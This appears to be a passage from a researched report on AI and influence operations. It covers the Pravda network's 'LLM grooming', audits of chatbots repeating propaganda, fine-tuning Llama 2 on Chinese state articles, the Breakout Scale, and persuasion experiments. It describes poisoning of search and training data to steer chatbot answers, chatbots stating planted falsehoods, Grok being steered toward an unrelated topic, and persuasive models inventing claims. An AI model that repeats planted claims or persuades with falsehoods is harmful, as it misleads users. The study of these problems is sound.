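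Propaganda can reach chatbot answers faster through search than through training data. A page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, while the next training run may be months away and the developer may filter the page out. Carl Miller, who co-founded a research unit at the British think tank Demos, points out in *AI Manipulation* that planting text on the live web works "without touching the model at all". Marketing firms already do something similar for brands, which they call generative engine optimisation, and Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business.

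Search is also easier to study than training data. Chatbots often link to the pages they used, and researchers can ask about a claim that is newer than the model. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to infer what it contains.

Planted pages work best in a data void, a topic with so little reliable material online that a few pages dominate the results. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gives an example. Russian state media claimed that Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot and instructor, died in a Russian strike on Ukraine in January 2025. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. The name had previously belonged to an obscure Danish immigrant in nineteenth-century America, so a search for the pilot would have found little except the invented story. Several chatbots repeated it as fact. Invented events easily create data voids because newspapers don't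 usually report that something didn't happen.

### The Pravda network

Publishing text in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it is called "LLM grooming", and most warnings about it concern the Pravda network. The network's sites write almost nothing themselves. They republish pro-Russian Telegram channels and Russian state media in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. (DFRLab is a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

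*Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. Other counts range from 150 to over 190 sites, probably in part because some researchers count subdomains separately. Most of the output is recent. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that found over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone.

The idea that chatbots are the intended audience comes from the American Sunlight Project (2025), which concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models". Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder reports that one has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. There is also good evidence that other Russian operators want to influence chatbots. John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide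 AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor under Western sanctions. One plan mentions 200,000 web pages for Germany and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month.

None of this proves what Pravda's operators want. The network began eight years before ChatGPT, and a site can have few readers because it is bad at attracting them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) adds that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while someone exploiting data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. The operators may also publish so much to impress whoever pays them.

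The Pravda network's articles have spread to places where AI companies collect text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. In April 2026, DFRLab reported Pravda content in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train models on. ISD found 919 outside websites that had linked to the network within a year. It examined one page from each of the 303 sites in English, and 81% of those pages, including ones from The Atlantic and Politico, treated the Pravda article as credible. Even a link in an article debunking Pravda can help the network, because search engines count links as signs of trust.

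### Why audits range from 5% to 71%

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories as fact a third of the time. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues found false claims in only 5% of answers.

Later audits used other questions. ISD's *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) counted citations of Russian state sources. Demos used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the Wagner Group's leader (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with NewsGuard's help. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026)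 sought out data voids.

| Audit | Models | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Sadeghi) | Ten, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat | On 15 Pravda stories; full wording unpublished | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 13, in English | Confirming the claim | 5% |
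| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 15, in each of five languages | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 (Nilsson-Julien) | One each from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral | On 50 claims, in English, French and German | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate debate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Claude | 30, in English | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
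| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | On data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% |

The choice of questions explains much of the range. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about widely debunked claims, five from NewsGuard's report, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They put each question to the chatbots 32 times in total. The chatbots linked to Pravda in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims, 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, and 20 of the 160 answers about the obscure details. The overall rate was 8%, but it could have been anywhere from 0% to 12.5% if the researchers had asked only one kind of question. Nearly all the links came from Copilot.

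They conclude that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. But the two explanations are compatible, since planted pages would have their greatest effect in a data void. Their study also reveals little about whether Pravda has affected training data, because a link shows what a search returned.

The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state sources. In ISD's audit, they did so in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to leading questions, and 24% of answers to the most hostile ones. One of the hostile questions was "Give me sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks or assassinations in Europe?" A chatbot that answers this with a Russian source has done more or less what the user asked. Only two links in the audit went to Pravda.

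GDI's high figures also depend on its scoring. When researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim. Counting only answers that presented a claim as true lowers the rates to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Chance also affects the results. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating flatly that the village had fallen.

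Demos found that another 30.9% of answers discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative. This is a fair criticism of every audit in the table, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask such questions.

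NPR's comparison with ordinary search is therefore more informative than any of the percentages. Chatbots let the false stories go unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. A results page passed if it had even one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, so users still had to choose the right link. The AI summaries that search engines put above their results did worse than the links, though Google's did much better than Bing's.

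### State media in the training data

The best evidence about training data concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for wording from about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese-language documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

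They then further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model, on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would have meant no change. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the retrained one answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese text, so the same articles would probably have less effect within a large commercial model's training data.

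Commercial models show a matching pattern. On the paper's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that human raters found the Chinese-language answer to a question about China more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. In a test covering 37 countries, ChatGPT and Claude described governments more favourably when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. People who write in those languages may have different opinions for other reasons, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that state media caused the slant.

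The researchers think this influence has so far been unintentional. China's government wrote for its own citizens, and AI companies collected the text because it was free and plentiful. But the results give governments a reason to influence chatbots on purpose.

### Slant from the developer

Developers also influence political answers directly, through the rules they follow, the examples they train models on, and the hidden instructions they give a model before each conversation. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, all identified it as a Russian atrocity except China's DeepSeek, which repeated the Chinese government's position.

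American companies have changed their models' political behaviour too. In May 2025, Grok raised the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Waight and colleagues mention xAI's admission that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards the topic. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Users noticed both cases because the results were odd, and they would be less likely to notice a subtler instruction.

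It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a slant comes from the developer or the training data. DeepSeek's answer about Bucha could have come from a censorship rule or from Chinese news reports. Comparing answers across languages helps somewhat, since a developer's rule would probably apply in every language, while state media should have the most effect in their own. But Waight and colleagues found that the effect of their extra training also spread to other languages.

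An Estonian benchmark tested models with web search turned off, so search results could not affect their answers. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that researchers asked neutral, leading and malicious questions in English, Estonian and Russian. Another model scored the answers after being calibrated against experts from Propastop, an Estonian group. Claude models took six of the top ten places. The Financial Times' *Europe’s AI champion Mistral vulnerable to Russian disinformation, study finds* reports a worse result for the French company. Developers train on much of the same public web text, so a good part of the difference probably comes from how they filter that text and train their models to respond.

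The country where a model was developed doesn't reliably predict which sources it will cite. In ISD's audit, ChatGPT cited more Russian state sources than DeepSeek did.

### What reduces the problem

Blocking known propaganda sites may not change chatbot answers much. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. Yet 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but Sadeghi reports something similar from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda and repeated Russian falsehoods from other sites instead.

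A chatbot could also check its answers against a database of debunked claims. NewsGuard sells one, and says in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* that its data "completely eliminated" false claims in a test where ordinary chatbots repeated them in one answer out of five. The company was testing its own product, presumably on claims it had already debunked, so the result is weak evidence that the database would stop new ones.

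Developers can also filter training data. The makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed Pravda and other domains under EU sanctions. Filtering by domain won't catch copies on other sites, and in the Chinese case only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains.

Citations let users see where a claim comes from, but a link without context can make a bad source look respectable. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers linked to Pravda without using it to support a false claim, and only one explicitly called the site a source of disinformation. Caveats also need to come early. When NPR asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the false story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and the answer didn't question the story until the sixth paragraph.

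A chatbot can also decline to answer when its sources are thin. Gemini sometimes refused ISD's biased questions, and it cited the fewest Russian state sources of the four chatbots. But a refusal also leaves users who ask about a rumour in good faith without an answer. Claude's answer about Volnoye was more useful because it stated who was making the claim and that no independent source had confirmed it.

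Publishers can help by fact-checking claims that have little reliable coverage. Morgan Wack, who also studied DC Weekly, told NPR that models may do much better on these questions once fact-checks of the claims enter their training data. A chatbot with web search can use a fact-check sooner, even one in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, has seen chatbots find and summarise a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

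## Measuring how far an operation spreads

An operation can't change anyone's mind if nobody sees it, so investigators usually start by asking how far its content spread. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, one against an Islamic cultural centre and one in its defence. The invitation to the first told people they could bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters turned up, against an estimated 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. When the agency's role became public in 2017, many analysts considered the operation a success, including Ben Nimmo, who then studied such operations from outside the platforms. Nimmo later pointed out that nobody could say whether it had succeeded without knowing what the agency had wanted.

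*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed avoiding this problem by recording where an operation's content had spread, rather than its effect on opinion. Nimmo later became an investigator at OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now rate operations on his scale.

### The six categories

The insertion point is the community where the operators first plant their content. A breakout happens when people outside the operation spread the content from there into a new community.

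| Category | What it takes | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish network that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes in 2017 and fell silent within hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose accounts reacted only to each other |
| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a Washington pizzeria, before newspapers reported it |
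| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | A *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Donald Trump's claim in 2016 that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, which Sputnik had promoted |
| Six | A policy response, another concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's theft of Democratic Party emails, whose release led the party's chairwoman to resign |

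In the first week of the construction company's campaign, its hundred fake residents post in the town's Facebook group that the new bridge would save ten minutes on the drive to the hospital. A few members like the posts, but nobody passes them on, so the campaign is in Category One. In the second week, the company opens accounts on Instagram and X, where the fake residents talk only to each other. This puts the campaign in Category Two, even if it hasn't gained any readers.

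In the third week, a real commuter copies the figure into a cycling group on Facebook and a real nurse repeats it to her followers on X. With breakouts on two platforms, the campaign reaches Category Three. It reaches Category Four when the local newspaper quotes one of the fake residents, Category Five when the mayor repeats the figure in a speech, and Category Six when the council brings forward its vote as a result.

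A rating describes an operation at one moment. If Facebook removes the accounts and the company starts again with five new ones, the campaign is back in Category One. According to Nimmo, the Internet Research Agency had little organic spread in 2014, reached the top of the scale in 2016, and was down to a single platform with limited breakout by October 2019. He thought operations rarely stay in Category Three, because stories that spread on several platforms soon attract journalists.

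Nimmo based the scale on events that a researcher can observe while an operation is still running, and he described the result as a measure of potential impact. The scale doesn't count the people an operation reaches or persuades, and a politician can repeat an operation's message to a small audience without persuading anyone.

### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

Two Chinese campaigns aimed at Americans are among the operations with the lowest ratings. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that "Data Center Bandwagon", the campaign about electricity bills in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), was in Category One. Anthropic gave the same rating to the Kenyan operator who ordered tweets in sets of 50.

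OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a typical Category Two operation, named after China's "nine-dash line" in the South China Sea and the dashes in the AI-generated posts. Its accounts attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy movement, among others. Often, only accounts in the same network replied to a post or reposted it. In one case, an operator staged a disagreement by attacking Hong Kong activists from one account and praising them in a reply from another.

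OpenAI made all the ratings below except the Bangladeshi one, which is Anthropic's. The rating for "Stop News" is the corrected one from OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

| Operation | Category | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | One | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity | SlashGear, OpenAI |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | One | One platform, with little or no engagement for most posts | OpenAI |
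| "Vague Focus" | Low Two | Several platforms, but little sign that real people shared the content | OpenAI |
| "Nine–emdash Line" | Two | Several platforms, with minimal engagement or none | OpenAI |
| "Stop News" | Two, previously Three | Up to 63,300 views for a video, but no sign of reposts or press coverage | OpenAI |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Two | Little engagement | Bot Mutiny |
| International Burke Institute | Low Three | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | OpenAI |
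| Bangladeshi fake news | Three | Videos on several channels, but no sign of a wider audience | Anthropic |
| "Fish Food" (Rybar) | High Three | Wide spread on X and Telegram, but no mainstream coverage | OpenAI |
| "Trolling Stone" | Low Four | Articles on regional news sites in Argentina | OpenAI |
| "No Bell" | Low Four | Articles on African news sites | OpenAI |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Four | Almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized online outlets | Bot Mutiny |
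| "Dark Clark" | Five | Public response from a member of the European Parliament | Bot Mutiny, Huo |

### Where the ratings go wrong

Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three, which doesn't fit the definition. Category Three requires breakouts on several platforms, and Anthropic found no wider audience on any. It put other operations that used several platforms in Category Two, and this one seems to belong there too. Perhaps the investigators rated it higher because of the number of places where the videos appeared.

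OpenAI made a similar mistake with "Stop News", but for a better reason. In October 2024 it put the operation in Category Three, largely because several British websites seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with it. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently used technical flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge. A year later, OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two. Independent organisations had appeared to be carrying the material by choice, and only someone who examined their websites could have discovered the error.

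The boundary with Category Four causes more trouble because a single article can move an operation across it. The Facebook pages in "Trolling Stone" typically had only a few hundred followers, but a few articles on regional news sites put the operation above "Fish Food", which had a tweet with over 150,000 views. "Stop News" is two categories below "Trolling Stone", although its YouTube channel recorded about 255,000 views. Reading the categories as a ranking by audience size would wrongly suggest that "Trolling Stone" had a larger audience than the other two.

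This order makes some sense, because a news site lends a story credibility that a fake account doesn't have, and other journalists may pick it up. But OpenAI seems to apply Category Four more loosely than the original paper did. Nimmo limited it to newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and other media that don't mainly publish online, and the content had to appear in the outlet's main publication, not just on its Twitter feed. Dr Godsin's article in South Africa's *Sunday Independent* arguably meets that standard, but many of the websites that published the Iranian operation's articles would not. Since Nimmo works at OpenAI, the change is probably deliberate, and it is reasonable now that so many people get their news from websites. However, Category Four ratings from 2020 and 2026 aren't quite comparable.

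Planted articles also make it harder to tell insertion from breakout. If a journalist notices a fake resident's post and quotes it, the content has broken out. But when the company emails an article to the editor under an invented name, publication in the newspaper is still insertion, because the editor was deceived but no reader has passed anything on.

"Fish Food" raises the same problem on social media. OpenAI rated it near the top of Category Three because many X and Telegram accounts posted its content, often to tens of thousands of followers. OpenAI could not establish how the texts got from ChatGPT to those accounts. The posts were breakout if independent users had picked up the texts, but insertion if Rybar controlled the accounts, since their followers were then the operation's own audience. Six accounts posted different tweets from one batch, which suggests coordination. That makes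 the high rating harder to justify unless other people spread the tweets further.

The only Category Five rating depends on one politician's reaction to a report about a school event in Peru. It also depends on whether the "Dark Clark" operators sent the forged email that led to the event, as they told their superior they had. If they did, the operation could arguably be rated Category Six, which includes "some other form of concrete action", because a school put on an event it would not otherwise have held. If someone else sent the email, OpenAI would have to justify the Category Five rating with another story.

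Press coverage of an exposed operation is also hard to classify. Nimmo counted hostile coverage as a possible breakout because it can introduce an operation to people who had never heard of it. By that reasoning, every campaign that newspapers write about after a threat report should move up to Category Four. The companies evidently don't count this coverage, and they are right not to if they want to know how well the operators did on their own.

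Some operations don't need to spread. A persona that spends months befriending thirty people in a political group would stay in Category One however much those people came to trust it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that would also cover individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and information contained in the models themselves. The last would include planted claims that chatbots repeat, which reach people without anyone sharing a post. The Chinese law-enforcement campaigns that OpenAI described also fit these categories poorly, and OpenAI did not rate them. One of their aims was to wear down individual dissidents, which required reaching only the dissidents themselves.

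### Six tweets from one prompt

The six "Fish Food" tweets that came from one prompt are the closest thing in these reports to an experiment on distribution. The account with over 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, and the one with 827 followers got 57 views. OpenAI concluded that the difference was more likely due to follower counts than to AI having written the text.

The same user, model and prompt also produced a tweet that almost nobody saw. The comparison is good evidence that using a model to write a post isn't enough to get it read.

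Comparing the six tweets can't show how much of the difference in views came from the accounts. The tweets had different wording, and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. An operator who thought one tweet was especially good might have posted it from the largest account. The tweets may have gone out at different times, and X's recommendation system may have favoured one of them after a few early reactions. Paid views could have inflated the larger figure. OpenAI recorded the follower counts on 26 January 2026, and they may have been different when the tweets appeared.

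Even if all the numbers are right, follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views. The large account had about 725 times as many followers as the small one, but its tweet had about 2,600 times as many views. The large account's tweet got roughly 25 views for every 100 followers, compared with 7 for the small account's.

The "Stop News" videos are a useful comparison because they all came from one TikTok account, which had about 1,900 followers. The most popular had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87, so a small account can sometimes reach a lot of people, and the subject, the timing or luck must account for much of the variation. TikTok shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow, so follower counts probably matter less there than on X.

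A researcher could separate the effect of a post's text from the effect of its distribution by having six accounts of different sizes each publish the same six harmless posts once, in random order over six weeks. Averaging the results by post and by account would then show how much each matters. The experiment would need to be repeated with many more posts, because a few unusually popular ones can dominate the average.

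### Views, people and real reactions

View counts are the easiest figures to find and to misread. They measure how often a platform displayed something, so ten views could be ten people or one person ten times. Nimmo notes that the estimate that the Internet Research Agency reached 126 million people on Facebook excludes the agency's other platforms and doesn't show how often each person saw the material. Adding the other platforms' totals would create new errors. For example, more of the agency's tweets were in Russian than in English, so a worldwide count of tweets is a poor measure of its reach in America.

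The number of distinct people is more useful, but it needs data that outsiders rarely have. For two platforms, it is

people reached = *A* + *B* − *AB*

where *A* and *B* are the numbers reached on each platform and *AB* is the number reached on both. If the bridge campaign reaches 8,000 people on Facebook and 5,000 on X, and 3,000 of them are the same people, it has reached 10,000 people and not 13,000. Facebook and X each know their own number, but neither can easily work out the overlap. An average can also mislead. If those 10,000 people account for 40,000 views, they saw the posts four times each on average, but most of them may have seen a post once while a few hundred enthusiasts saw dozens.

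Likes and comments at least require somebody to do something, though that somebody may work for the operator. Investigators therefore try to estimate what share of the engagement is genuine:

genuine share = (*E* − *F*) / *E*

Here *E* is the total number of likes, shares and comments, and *F* is the number from the operation's own accounts. The result is only as accurate as the list of fake accounts. Suppose all 100 fake residents and 10 real ones like a post. The genuine share is 10/110, or 9%. If investigators have identified only 80 of the fake accounts, they will count the other 20 as real people and get 30/110, or 27%. An operation that hides its accounts well will therefore look more popular than a careless one with the same real audience.

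Researchers can also count the outlets that carried a story, and distinctive errors make the copies easier to find. In early 2020, an Iranian operation wrote "U.S. navay", and researchers could use the misspelling to find every site that had copied the text unedited. OpenAI similarly used an unusual hashtag to trace the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi from a user's status report to X, Pixiv and Blogspot. But ten sites that automatically republish one article reflect at most one editor's decision, and an outlet's total readership is only an upper limit on how many people read one article.

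### Bought followers, boasts and missing posts

Follower counts are unreliable because operators can buy or steal accounts that already have followers. In "Vague Focus", an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers. Someone had created it in November 2014 under another name, tweeted for three days, and then left it silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considers this pattern typical of accounts that operators have taken over and repurposed. Many of the 17,000 may have followed the original owner, or may not be people. Operators can also buy views, as the Malaysian platform's setting for artificial views showed.

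Operators' reports to their superiors contain figures that nobody else has. Operators have reason to exaggerate their results, as they did in "Dark Clark", so unflattering figures are more credible. The Chinese law-enforcement user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares and comments may have come from the unit's own accounts.

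The same user claimed more success against individual dissidents, saying that some had lost followers, posted less or given up. The outside evidence is mixed. The X accounts of two prominent targets, Li Ying and Hui Bo, were still active at the end of November 2025. However, X had restricted Hui's account, and searches for his name brought up impostor accounts with his photograph. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the operators' false reports had caused the restriction.

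Platforms create another gap in the evidence when they remove posts. The Takaichi campaign looks like a complete failure in what OpenAI could find. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. But according to the user's report, platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, and only the platforms have records of how many people those accounts reached. They may have had more readers than the accounts that survived, since popular posts attract more complaints, or they may have had almost none if the platforms caught them within hours.

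The hardest bias to correct is that researchers can study only the operations somebody caught. Suppose 90 of every 100 operations are clumsy and 10 are skilful, and investigators catch 80% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilful ones. They will find 72 clumsy operations and one skilful one, and may conclude that about 1% of operations are skilful when the true share is 10%. If the skilful ones also reach more people, published cases will make the typical operation look less successful than it is.

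The bias can also favor widely seen operations, because one that reaches millions of people is more likely to attract an investigator. Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" it has found, rather than as typical misuse. AI companies can also find an operation from its prompts, so their reports include failures that a platform or a newspaper would never have noticed, which probably lowers the average rating.

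Bans can also cut operations short, so a low rating may mean that an operation was bad at finding readers or that a company stopped it before it found them. Sometimes an operation continues after a ban. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently discovered part of the "Nine–emdash Line" network on X, where the network had kept posting after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

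## Measuring whether readers change their minds

A tweet with 150,000 views may not have changed anyone's mind. To find out whether a text persuades, researchers have to compare people who read it with similar people who didn't. The surest way to get two similar groups is to run an experiment.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues asked about 1,200 Americans how much they supported a public smoking ban, on a scale from 0 to 100 (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). Each person then read one randomly assigned text: a persuasive message from a GPT-3 model, a persuasive message from another member of the public, or a neutral text on a topic such as the history of skiing. Everyone then rated the ban again.

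The people who read the neutral text were the control group. Anyone who answers the same question twice may give a different answer the second time for reasons unrelated to the message, and the control group shows how large this drift is. Random assignment spreads smokers, Republicans and people in a bad mood roughly evenly across the groups. The effect of a message is then approximately

effect = average change in the message group − average change in the control group

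The model's messages raised support for the ban by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.3). Messages by ordinary people raised it by about as much, 3.4 points.

Researchers compare experiments that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations.

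"Points" can mean two different things in this research. Some studies report an average on a 100-point scale. A 4-point rise in that average could come from every reader moving slightly, and it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Other studies report the share of people who agree with a claim, so a rise of 4 percentage points means four more people in every hundred agree.

Good experiments also include a follow-up, in which researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

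### Propaganda articles and reworded slogans

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao et al., 2024) compares articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. The researchers took six articles that investigators had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. In December 2021, they showed some of these articles to 8,221 American adults. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border.

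Among people who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main claim. Agreement was 47.4% among readers of the original articles and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make the intended point. Without them, agreement among GPT-3's readers rose to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for the original articles.

With better-written prompts and only the best of three articles on each subject, GPT-3 reached 52.7%. But the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles. An operator would have to run a similar survey to choose as well as they did, and some of the chosen articles probably scored highest by chance.

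These effects are much larger than the few points in the smoking experiment. Most people have strong opinions about smoking, but few had presumably ever wondered whether Saudi Arabia was paying for a wall, and they were asked soon after reading an article that answered the question. The researchers rightly told everyone at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources, so nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted. GPT-3 is now very old, so the study's main value is historical. It established, as the DC Weekly survey did later, that even an early model could roughly match working propagandists.

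Operators also use repetition to make an opinion look common. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether rewording the message each time helps. They collected copied posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. The paraphrases had a 44% more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning. The 1,200 participants saw copied posts, paraphrased posts or unrelated ones.

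Neither the copied nor the paraphrased posts significantly increased belief in the campaigns' claims across the whole sample. The paraphrased posts did make people think that more of the public agreed with the broad story, by 1.7 points. The copied posts had a smaller effect of 1.2 points, which could have been chance. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance too, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing works better. People were also less willing to share the copied posts than the control posts, but paraphrased posts had no clear effect on willingness to share. On this evidence, paraphrasing helps operators more by hiding the repetition than by persuading readers.

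### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections, which an article can't. The largest study of persuasion by chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 points further on a 100-point scale than reading a 200-word message it had written, a 41% larger effect. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

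The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what made a difference.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
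| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The figure for personal information suggests that collecting profiles of voters, as the builder of the Malaysian platform did, does little to make messages more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But these experiments only tested whether a model produces more persuasive arguments when given information about the recipient. A profile may still help an operator decide whom to contact.

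Operators don't need the largest model either. The persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a second model chose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An AI company that bans an operator therefore can't assume the operator's substitute will be much less persuasive.

The successful changes mostly worked by getting more factual claims into the conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models didn't always have enough true claims. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when it was told to concentrate on facts. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David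 Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth.

This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a model persuaded people much less when it had to be accurate. The likely explanation is that a model can find plenty of true facts on either side of an argument about taxes, but few to support a false conspiracy theory. An operator can therefore be both accurate and persuasive when promoting an ordinary policy, but not when claiming that a bridge failed an inspection it passed.

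Models now persuade better than expert humans in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. In the experiments with debaters, the models moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters moved them by 8.3. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points. Practising against the AI that had beaten them helped the debaters only slightly.

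However, the models' advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to messages of about 55 words, sent at a human typing speed. Under these limits, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. This is a serious limitation for anyone running fake accounts, because an account posing as a neighbour would look suspicious if it answered a Facebook comment within a second with 300 words of statistics. An AI persona that writes like a person would lose most of its advantage over human persuaders, though it would still cost far less than a champion debater.

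### Voters and petitions

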